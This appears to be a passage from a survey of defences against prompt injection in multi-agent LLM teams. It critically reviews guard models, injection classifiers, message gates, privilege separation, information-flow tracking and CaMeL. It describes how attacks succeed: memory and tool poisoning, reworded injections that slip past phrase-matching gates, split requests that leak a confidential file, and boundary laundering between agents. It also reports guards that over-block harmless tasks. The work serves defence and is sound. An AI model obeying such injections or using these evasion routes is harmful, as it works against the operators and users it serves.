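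| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26% | 9.38% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Tool attack | 54.06% | 18.09% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.16% | 39.65% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Communication hijacking | 13.99% | 2.32% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Average | 34.62% | 17.36% | 16.51% | 5.37% |

SAIGuard's average is about 11 points lower than XG-Guard's. Memory poisoning accounts for 80% of that difference and the tool attack for most of the rest. On prompt injection, where the attackers try to mislead the others about mathematics problems, the two differ by 0.57 points. G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard on prompt injection in the star topology (7.09% against 10.19%) and the random topology (7.54% against 8.93%).

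The gain on memory poisoning is large partly because the older detectors performed unusually poorly. In the random topology, attacks succeeded 37.50% of the time with XG-Guard and 39.69% with G-Safeguard. Both detectors had kept this rate below 7% in Pan and colleagues' tests, although undefended teams were also less vulnerable there.

A different way of counting may explain some of this. With XG-Guard, teams under memory attack answered 78.44% of questions correctly, and attack success was 38.99%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so an attack could apparently count as successful even when at least half of the agents gave the right answer.

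In tests of attacks on individual agents, SAIGuard also intervened earlier than the older detectors, replacing the malicious prompts it detected with harmless ones. A successful detection could therefore stop an agent from ever acting as an attacker. The older detectors have to recognise the attacker from its replies and can then only isolate it. Earlier intervention is an advantage for an operator who can inspect everything that enters an agent, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether simulation detects attacks better than the older methods do.

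SAIGuard also improved accuracy. On the tool attack, teams completed 88.16% of tasks with SAIGuard, 68.15% with XG-Guard and 40.15% without a defence. Keeping the agents in the team probably contributed, although stopping more attacks would also have raised accuracy. The main comparison covers only teams under attack, so it doesn't show how much SAIGuard's false alarms would disrupt teams that aren't.

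### Messages that look ordinary

*SAIGuard* reports no test on messages deliberately made to look ordinary. Its prompt, tool and memory attacks follow the settings of earlier detector papers, and its hijacking test replaces normal messages with malicious ones. Its reported tests do not include the attacks that weakened G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

SAIGuard relies on text embeddings, so it may miss a harmful message whose embedding is nearly the same as a harmless one's. The simulation would start from nearly the same numbers and probably end with similar states. Passing the message through the graph could magnify the small difference. The pilot experiment was meant to show this, but it used a tool attack and did not test disguised messages.

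Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence, for example by using confidence to adjust a graph detector's anomaly scores. SAIGuard could use such a score for messages between agents. The score would not help with a poisoned document or tool result from outside, which has no token probabilities from the agents' own models.

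## September 2025 to July 2026: guard models that read the messages

Guard models check the words of a text rather than its token probabilities or a single embedding, so an operator can use one to screen anything an agent reads, including documents from outside the team.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these guards in *Llama Guard*. They labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or as one of six kinds of harmful content, and trained a small Llama 2 model on three-quarters of them. The guard's input contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. The operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as the first word as a score and compare it with a threshold.

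In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever list it receives, so an operator can supply different rules without retraining it. The original six categories cover subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm, but not prompt injection. According to *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which describes a competing classifier, the later Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only about 0.06 on a test of subtle injections.

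### What injection classifiers catch

Newer classifiers look specifically for injection. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four guards at the online marketplace eBay on 47,611 examples. Two were versions of Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. The others were Jev, a commercial model designed to return probabilities for decisions, and GPT-5.5, prompted to judge each text. The first two columns of figures use the default threshold of 50%.

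| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught if 1% of harmless texts are flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 46 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 3,890 ms |

At the default threshold, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless texts than of the attacks. GPT-5.5 did far better but took almost four seconds per text, and that delay would add up quickly when eight agents exchange messages for three rounds.

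A common compromise is to let a fast classifier decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a stronger model. It failed here because the classifiers were often confidently wrong. The 86M version gave the attacks it missed an average probability of about 1% of being attacks. To miss fewer than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to refer more than 91% of all texts to GPT-5.5, and it then blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless ones. It blocked so many partly because Lan and colleagues had set the threshold for GPT-5.5 very low to avoid missing attacks.

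About 86% of the attacks in this test came from one benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, so the figures mostly describe that kind of attack. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the three best models caught 96% to 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a different benchmark, which has 150 attacks and 150 harmless requests. With so few harmless requests, the threshold for that rate depends on one or two of them.

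False-alarm rates vary just as much. *Semalith v1.4* reports that the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly every attack on some benchmarks but flagged 96% of a set of harmless agent requests, almost the reverse of what Lan and colleagues found. Many guards also react to particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found false-positive rates of 2.65% for Llama Guard 4, 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and 10.62% for Granite on harmless prompts containing three words typical of injections. An operator can't infer a guard's error rates from a published benchmark and has to measure them on the team's own messages.

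### Where to put the guard

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input guards, which check user requests, tool results and stored memories, from output guards, which check replies and tool calls. An output guard can also check the messages an agent sends to other agents. Output guards take more time because they have to wait for the model's output and have more text to process.

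Early experiments on spreading attacks did not settle whether a guard between agents stops anything that a guard at the system's entrance misses. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), from Oracle, compares the two using GPT-5.6-Terra agents. Local guards check each agent's user input, tool results and tool calls. A second set of guards checks the content of messages against each agent's "charter", which lists the subjects it may send and receive. A Gemma 4 model does all the checks. The table gives attack success on *ACIArena* (where attacks pass from agent to agent), on a benchmark of single agents with tools, and on all six benchmarks together.

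| Guards in use | *ACIArena* | Single agents with tools | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.6% | 27.1% |
| Local guards | 23.8% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Message content | 12.0% | 36.6% | 21.7% |
| Both | 12.0% | 14.2% | 5.1% |

Checks on message content halved the success rate of attacks that pass between agents, while the local guards made almost no difference to it. The local guards accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks on single agents. Adding fixed rules about message formats and which agents may write to each other lowered the overall attack success rate slightly further, to 4.8%. The complete system's loss of performance on harmless tasks stayed within the limit Kachuee and colleagues had set.

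The charters may have suited these benchmarks unusually well, because another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote them after reading each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, but not the final test cases. A charter also limits what messages can be about but does not check whether they are true, so it would not stop the wrong closing day from spreading through the museum team.

### The multi-agent defence pipeline and its 0%

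An earlier design also split the checking between input and output, but protected a single answering model. In September 2025, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested two versions in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. In one, a guard agent checks each answer before the user sees it, and can remove sensitive text, enforce a format or block the answer. In the other, a coordinator agent first classifies the user's request. If the request looks like an attack, the coordinator returns a fixed refusal without passing the request to the answering model.

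Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% across 400 evaluations of 55 attacks, but half of those evaluations had no defence and served as the comparison. Of the 200 defended evaluations, 100 tested a simple pattern-matching filter with rules based on the same attack collection, and only 50 tested each agent design. The attack success rate was also 0% with the filter, so the experiment gives no evidence that the guard agents were better than the filter.

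The undefended models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B, resisted 145 of the 200 attacks against them. Requests to delegate a task to another agent always succeeded, while direct attempts to override the models' instructions never did. For some categories, therefore, a 0% attack success rate with the defence shows no improvement.

Testing a guard on a fixed list of attacks can show that it catches those attacks, and repeating the test can reveal whether an update has broken something. The test gives little evidence about attacks outside the list. Each agent design faced only 15 different attacks, which the experimenters repeated to reach 50 runs. The experimenters chose the attacks by hand, but even if they had drawn them at random from all attacks, a guard that misses 18% of attacks would have a 5% chance of catching all 15. An attacker who fails can also try something else.

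In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that researchers still tested defences mainly on hand-written templates, even though 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated searches to generate injections. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

A low attack success rate is also informative only alongside a false-positive rate, because a guard that refuses every request would score 0% too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues say their pipelines preserved normal use, but they report neither a false-positive rate nor a delay. Only three of their 55 attacks span several turns of conversation.

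### Instructions built up over several messages

A guard that checks one message at a time can miss an instruction whose parts arrive separately. One published example has three requests: find a strategy document, look up a contact at another company, and email the document to that contact. Each is routine office work, but together they leak a confidential file. In a team, the three requests might go to different agents.

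Showing the guard the whole conversation helps only partly. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested this on 2,400 conversations, but its classifiers read at most 512 tokens and so missed the end of long conversations. The best F1 score was 0.704, lower than for single messages. *SpecGuard* (2026) adds that guards in the Llama Guard tradition do not base their verdicts on the order of events, even when they receive the full history.

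ShadowMem, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, released in May 2026, keeps its own notes instead. One small model, Qwen3-4B, has two jobs. As memory manager, it updates a short record of what the user wants, what has looked risky and which known attack patterns fit. As judge, it reads this record before each action and approves or rejects the action:

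mₜ = M( mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁ )

dₜ, eₜ = J( aₜ | mₜ )

Here *m*ₜ is the record at turn *t*, and *s*ₜ₋₁ is the previous step, including the action, the tool's result and any new instruction from the user. The proposed action is *a*ₜ, the decision is *d*ₜ, and the reason given to the operator is *e*ₜ. Because the record is short and the judge never rereads the full history, the total amount it reads grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, rather than to the square of that number.

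In the strategy-document example, the record showed first that the file was confidential and then that the contact worked elsewhere. The judge approved the search and the lookup but rejected the email.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained both roles by reinforcement learning. The judge earns a point for each correct decision and loses one for each mistake. The record's reward also depends on later decisions:

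reward(mₜ) = Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · cₖ

The sum runs from turn *t* to the end of the task, and *c*ₖ is 1 if the decision at turn *k* was correct and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.25, a record scores 1 for a correct decision in the same turn, 0.25 for one in the next turn and about 0.06 for one in the turn after that. This rewards the model for keeping details that matter only later. A penalty on records over 2,500 characters keeps them short.

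In the first test, the user attacked a GPT-5.1 agent by leading it through a chain of harmless-looking steps. In the second, the attacks were injections in the tool results of a GPT-4o-mini agent, and the results are averages over five attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Guard | Chain of requests | Injected tool results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% / 100.0% | 49.3% / 62.2% |
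| Judge without a record, untrained | 62.5% / 79.2% | 5.4% / 29.7% |
| Judge without a record, trained | 16.7% / 77.8% | 5.4% / 51.4% |
| Judge and record, untrained | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 5.4% |
| Judge and record, both trained | 8.3% / 94.4% | 0.7% / 59.5% |

The untrained version with a record stopped every attack by rejecting nearly everything. Replacing Qwen3-4B with the larger GPT-5-mini hardly helped, with 0% of harmless tasks completed in the first test and 8.1% in the second. A model asked to write down security concerns will probably find some in almost any task, and an untrained judge may treat each one as a reason to refuse. Training let a few attacks through but restored most of the useful work.

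Both tests used small samples. The attack success rates in the first are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it used 24 attacks and that 8.3% means two succeeded. In the second, the gap between 62.2% and 59.5% is probably one task out of 37.

The record of the user's intent mattered most against injected tool results. Without it, attack success rose from 0.7% to 7.5% and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, presumably because the judge had no request to compare the agent's actions with. Attackers who knew how the guard worked and could read its notes succeeded in up to 25% of cases when they were the user, but never when they could only plant text in tool results.

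The trained guard processed about 7,000 extra tokens per task in the first test, compared with 12,900 for a trained judge that read the full history. In the second test, the guard processed about 2,700 to 3,400. These tokens go through a small model that an operator can run locally, so they cost much less than they would with a frontier model.

The same experiments support the claim that checking tool results individually fails against spread-out injections, but less strongly than Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary injection classifier let through 35.7% of the spread-out attacks and at most 12.5% of the simpler ones. But with Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 agents, some of the simpler attacks succeeded more often than the spread-out ones.

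Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested ShadowMem only on single agents and left teams to future work. In a team, most agents receive their task from another agent, not from the user. If a compromised agent rewrites an injected instruction as a task for the next agent, that agent's guard could record the attacker's goal as the user's intent. To prevent this, the guards would probably need to share the user's original request.

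### ChannelGuard: a gate on every channel

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, July 2026) is built for a team of agents in which a planner divides a question among three workers and a synthesiser combines their answers. The workers can use a tool and a shared memory. Gates check the user's request, the planner's subtasks, tool results, memories, the workers' answers and the combined text before the final reply.

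Each gate uses a small embedding model instead of a language model. It compares every sentence with 20 phrases typical of attacks and takes the highest similarity as the text's risk:

risk(t) = max cos( e(s), e(b) )

Here *s* runs over the sentences in text *t* and *b* over the phrases, *e* gives the embedding, and cos is cosine similarity. The gate blocks the text if the risk is 0.60 or more, keeps only the first two sentences if the risk is from 0.42 up to 0.60, and passes the text unchanged if the risk is below 0.42. Scoring sentences separately prevents a long harmless passage from diluting the score of a malicious sentence.

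The attacks are meant to make the team print a harmless marker. The next table shows attack success without and with the gates, for 30 questions per cell. In the last row, the attack is an injected directive for all the workers to agree on an answer.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the user's request | 33.3% → 16.7% | 80.0% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 10.0% |
| Same, reworded to avoid typical phrases | 66.7% → 66.7% | 63.3% → 60.0% | 56.7% → 56.7% |
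| Injected tool result | 0% → 0% | 6.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Injected memory | 0% → 0% | 3.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Pressure on workers to agree | not run | 6.7% → 0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |

The gates clearly helped Qwen and Llama against direct injections. The gain for GPT-5 was not statistically significant. On GPT-5, ChannelGuard stopped six attacks that had succeeded without it, but one attack succeeded only with it. If the gates had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. In Hossain, Nipu and colleagues' other runs of the same set-up on GPT-5, the attack success rates were 6.7% and 10.0%, which also shows how much results on 30 questions can vary.

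Even without the gates, the systems resisted almost all injected tool results and memories, so the gates had little left to improve. The same is true of pressure on the workers, the attack closest to injection spreading inside a team, which succeeded in only 2 of 30 runs on each open model without the gates.

### Which layer stopped the attack

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues recorded whether each attack succeeded and, if not, what stopped it. They counted a run as a leak if the marker appeared in the final answer. They attributed each safe run to a gate if one had blocked the attack, then to the cloud provider's content filter if that had blocked it, and otherwise to the model. The table covers 90 attacks per model, delivered through tool results and two kinds of poisoned memory.

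| Agents' model | Gates | Stopped by gate | Stopped by provider's filter | Credited to model | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | On | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 36 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 0 | 0 | 84 | 6 |
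| Qwen3-4B | On | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five undefended systems had no leaks, but for different reasons. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter stopped 54 of the 90 attacks. An operator who moved the team to another provider would lose that filter, and could not foresee this from the attack success rate alone. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues call such protection "borrowed safety". A gate that is part of the application stays in place when the model changes.

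The method credits a gate whenever it blocks something, even if the attack would have failed anyway. With Llama, it credited the gates with stopping all 90 attacks, though none had succeeded in the undefended runs. Only a comparison with those runs shows whether a layer was necessary.

The "model" column also includes refusals caused by a verifier, which the method counts as the model's own resistance. Even with the gates off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every worker's answer for safety. According to the detailed log, this verifier accounted for 59 of Qwen's 84 safe outcomes and 22 of Llama's 90.

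Hossain, Nipu and colleagues suggest that whether a provider filters prompts matters more than whether a model is open or closed. This is doubtful for direct injections, because Azure's filter stopped only six of the 30 aimed at GPT-5. Even if all six would have succeeded without it, the success rate against GPT-5 would have been 53%, well below the 80% against Qwen.

### False alarms, cost and reworded attacks

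The published false-positive rates with ChannelGuard are 0% for the two open models and 3.3% for GPT-5, down from 6.7% for GPT-5 without it. The 0% for Qwen is hard to reconcile with the log, which lists eight of 30 harmless runs as refusals after the verifier flagged an answer. Six such refusals also occurred with the gates off, so the gates were not the main cause. The gates did not change any of the three models' accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems.

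A gate takes about 5 ms per check on an ordinary processor. On the open models, the gates on user requests and tool results together added about 78 ms per run, while one call to an agent's model took between 1.3 and 4 seconds. Blocking an attack at the entrance also avoids later model calls, so runs with direct injections finished three to four times faster. The gates have no model fees. The experiments, including the verifier, cost about 2.3 cents per run with cloud models and 0.6 cents with local ones.

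The phrase list partly overlaps with the wording of the test attacks. Several phrases contain the marker that the attacks are designed to make agents print, and one of these phrases triggered the most blocks. When the experimenters replaced the marker in the attacks with a random word, the gates still blocked 90 of 90 attacks on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama, so the surrounding wording was usually enough to trigger a block.

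Changing that wording defeated the gates, as the second row of the attack table shows. A Claude-based classifier that read the user's request did better. It stopped every reworded attack on the open models, but 43.3% of them succeeded on GPT-5. The classifier reads the request before any agent does, so its verdict shouldn't depend on the agents' model, and either the attacks or the classifier's behaviour probably differed between the cloud and local runs.

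## January to October 2026: limiting what a message can do

ChannelGuard's gates failed against reworded attacks because a gate can only stop attacks it recognises. An architectural defence instead limits what a model can reach or trigger, even if it follows an injected instruction. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* describes the goal for teams of agents as keeping each message a "bounded contribution" to another agent's work, not a signal that controls it.

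### Separating the reader from the actor

The simplest design of this kind has two agents. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an email assistant into a reader, which sees incoming emails but can't send any, and an actor, which can send emails but sees only the reader's summary. The summary is in JSON, a text format for data with named fields. The platform never gives the reader the sending tool, so no injected instruction can make the reader use it.

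Cheng and Tsao tested the design on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single GPT-5-mini agent. When one agent still did everything but had to write its summary in JSON, 92 of the attacks succeeded (14.18%). With two agents, two attacks succeeded when the summaries were free text (0.31%) and none did when they were JSON. Separating the tools therefore mattered far more than the format. Injected content still got into 63.7% of the JSON summaries, but the actor didn't act on it.

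These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because every attack in the set had worked once and some would have failed on a second try even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive the summary, or measure how well the two agents handled ordinary email.

### AgentSys: a new worker for every tool call

In *AGENTSYS*, released in February, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation to every tool call. In a conventional agent, a tool's whole output stays in the model's input for the rest of the task, so an injected instruction can affect each later decision. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they entered with the first call, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth.

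Suppose the main agent of the museum team needs the closing day from a web page. AgentSys would proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing the page, the main agent lists the fields it will accept and their types. Here it asks for one text field, the closing day.
2. The tool fetches the page, and AgentSys passes the raw text to a new worker agent. The worker sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
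3. The worker extracts the closing day. If it needs another tool, a second worker handles that tool's output. Before a worker can do anything with outside effects, such as sending an email, a validator has to approve. The validator is a model that sees the user's request, the calls so far and the proposed call, but no raw tool output.
4. If the validator refuses, another model deletes anything in the page that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a set number of attempts, it returns an error.
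5. Ordinary code checks that the worker's result is valid JSON. The main agent receives the result, and AgentSys discards everything else the worker read or wrote.

The last step checks that the result is valid JSON, but not that it contains only the fields the main agent requested, so the check is weaker than the phrase "fixed format" suggests. A text field can also hold any text, including an instruction. If the main agent obeys that instruction, no other defence stops it, because the validator checks only the workers' calls.

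Even so, few attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. When not under attack, the agents also completed slightly more of their harmless tasks, 64.36% against 63.54% without a defence. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the main agent's shorter memory, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so the gain amounts to about one task. Under attack, the completion rate rose more, from 48.27% to 52.87%. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens, 3.25 million instead of 0.82 million.

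Most of the protection came from isolating the workers. Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%, while the validator and the deletion step without isolation left it at 8.62%. Those two parts mainly helped the system complete harmless tasks, since it completed only 56.10% of them with isolation alone. Cleaning every tool output in advance gave the lowest attack success, 0.18%, but completion fell to 50.85%, presumably because the cleaning also deleted information the agents needed.

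Wen and colleagues then attacked the field-based channel directly. An injection written by hand to add content to the worker's result succeeded 1.43% of the time, and an attacker model that rewrote its injections after each failure succeeded 2.06% of the time. Both rates are unweighted averages across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The attacker model succeeded in 6.94% of banking cases, less than 1% of Slack and office cases, and no travel cases. Banking tasks may be harder to protect because they often take an account number or an amount from a document, and a false value there does damage without any instruction.

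### Removing free text from the channel

An earlier defence deals with the text fields that AgentSys leaves open. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) consider a personal assistant that negotiates with another company's agent, for instance to book a hotel. One model converts each incoming message into entries from a closed list, such as star rating and price per night. Code then checks that every value is allowed, so a room type must be one of the permitted types and a price must be a number. The code replaces names that nobody could list in advance with labels such as "hotel_1", and restores them when the assistant replies. No field can therefore carry an injected instruction to the assistant, even if the converting model makes a mistake.

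A second firewall makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by turning a home address into a region. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both firewalls on a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. For GPT-5, the success rate fell from 60% to 3% for attacks that try to manipulate the assistant, and from 84% to 10% for those that try to extract private data.

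Each subject needs its own list of fields, which a model derives from earlier harmless conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that the method can't protect a general search assistant, whose job is to read text. Many agent teams have the same problem; an editor agent, for example, can't improve a museum leaflet that it receives only as "text_1".

### Four controls in a six-agent team

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, combines several limits in the team that analyses financial documents. It lists 14 attack routes in four categories, with 50 injections for each route:

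- **Direct injection** has three routes, all through the user's input to the orchestrator.
- **Indirect injection** has four, through documents, replies from outside services, altered data formats and tool descriptions.
- **Injection between agents** has four. A compromised agent can put instructions in its reply, write so much that the recipient's system prompt drops out of view, imitate the format of system messages, or cause a request to an agent outside the intended path.
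- **Cascading injection** has three, which make the orchestrator misdirect tasks, combine results wrongly or fail to stop.

The first control adds a cryptographic signature to every message, along with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task, and the agents that contributed earlier. Recipients set unsigned messages aside. The second checks the format and length of each message that enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to check for instructions. The third gives each agent only the tools its role requires, and the network enforces this limit. The fourth compares traffic with a graph of expected routes and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences. The table shows attack success with each control alone and with all four.

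| Control | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Route monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing messages had its largest effect on injection between agents. It had no effect on direct or indirect injection, since a poisoned document reaches the first agent without being sent as a signed message. The boundary checks worked best against indirect injection. Restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but the other attacks mostly continued because an agent can do a lot of harm with the tools it is allowed.

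Some of the figures are hard to explain. The boundary checks also cover messages between agents and limit their length, yet the success rate of attacks in that category stayed at exactly 31%. The paper credits signing with stopping three of the four attack routes between agents, but not the fourth, overlong messages, which succeeded 28% of the time without the controls. If that route were unaffected and the other three fell to zero, the category average would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%.

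The overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four controls. The 4.2% doesn't quite match the table either, because weighting the last row by the number of routes gives about 3.2%. The rates for separate categories are more useful to an operator than the overall rate, since a team that reads no outside documents faces a different mix of attacks. Each rate is the highest among three older models. The experimenters refined their injections against the system prompts but not against the four controls, so an attacker who knew about the controls might do better.

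The controls added 225 milliseconds to a 15-message workflow that took 4.8 seconds without them. The classifier's false-positive rate was 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, the classifier would flag at least one message in about 30% of harmless 15-message workflows. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* does not report how many tasks the protected team still completed.

### What a signature proves

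A signature shows that the holder of a particular key produced a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true or that its sender was reasoning correctly. If the museum team's web reader takes "Tuesdays" from an out-of-date page when the right answer is "Mondays", its signature on the wrong answer is still valid. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction also signs its next message with its own key. Signing stops outsiders from forging or altering messages but does little against an infected agent.

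Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". In their four-agent team, a reviewer approves actions and an executor carries them out. The executor requires a signed, single-use approval for the specific task, and software separately checks the action against a written policy. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a compromised version that held the signing key. Every unsafe action went ahead with signatures alone, as it had with no defence, but none did with the policy check alone.

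That comparison used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, in a single run. Safin and colleagues also derived the policy from the labels they used to score the results, so it could hardly be wrong. They repeated the main tests with a short list of permitted actions, written without those labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote both policies, and a company would have to write its own without such labels.

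### Following information through the team

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out that existing policy engines mostly decide whether one agent's tool call is permitted, so they can miss where the request came from. In a team, a harmful request may come from an agent with few permissions and reach a trusted agent that is allowed to carry it out.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a defence that records the whole path information takes during a task. It builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow wherever information passes between them. Each has a fixed label, such as "unverified" for an agent from an outside developer or "high sensitivity" for a tool that opens doors. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path with a list of rules. One rule blocks any path from an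 unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.

Ji and colleagues demonstrate the rule in a smart home, where an unverified web-browsing agent asks a trusted lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open it, and does so when SEAgent is not in use. SEAgent keeps the door locked because the path begins at an unverified agent.

SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. The evidence for teams is more limited, because the smart-home attack is a case study. Ji and colleagues also tested teams of five and nine agents on useful work, but they switched off the policy rules because the tools were simulated, so the results don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work. For single agents with three or more tools, SEAgent blocked 5.13% of harmless tasks. In the museum team, a similar rule might prevent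 an agent from publishing the leaflet because the opening hours came from a website.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the information itself. It uses seven, including labels for sensitive data, stolen credentials and sending something outside. The labels stay attached when an agent forwards, summarises or rewrites the content. The software delays actions that can't be undone until it has examined the complete workflow. If one agent reads a password, a second rewrites the text and a third tries to email it to an outsider, the label connects the first step to the last.

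Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow lowered average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the guard model GuardAgent lowered it to 27.5%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. Much of this test concerns harmful requests from users, but the reduction was similar on the prompt injection benchmark, from 71.8% to 11.8%. The clearest evidence for tracking information between agents is that attack success was 22.8% in a version where only three of the seven labels could cross from one agent to another.

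SafeFlow still depends on recognising risky content, because a language model assigns some of the labels. Attacks designed to hide the labels or disguise the destination succeeded 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. The defence also added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

### When secure agents form an insecure team

CaMeL, a defence for single agents (not the CAMEL framework from the G-Safeguard tests), tracks information and also fixes in advance which tools the agent may use and in what order. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes these steps as a program. A second model, which has no tools, processes all untrusted content. Injected text can't add a step to the program because the planning model never receives it.

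*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this protection can fail when every agent in a team uses CaMeL separately. In the paper, an orchestrator got a list of job applicants from a database agent, then put a summary of the list into its instruction to a notification agent. The database contained an injection, which the orchestrator and the database agent both correctly treated as data. But the notification agent treated the orchestrator's whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

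Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of values hidden from the next agent's planning model. For example, the instruction might be "send the provided content to the recipient", with the content and the recipient's name passed as values. The software rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool.

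They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents under an orchestrator. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed a boundary in the way just described. Because the separate CaMeL agents already stopped nearly every attack, this benchmark can show only a small improvement from multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence, but the experimenters caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

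How much these defences reduce task success depends heavily on the model. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for agent teams, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. For the same reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that fixed plans don't suit open negotiations, in which an agent has to respond to what the other side proposes.

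Multi-CaMeL also requires the agents to form a tree in which each takes instructions from only one other, so it doesn't cover discussions in which agents write to one another freely, such as those on the random graphs of the standard test. Outside data can still decide which planned steps the agents take, though it can't add new ones.

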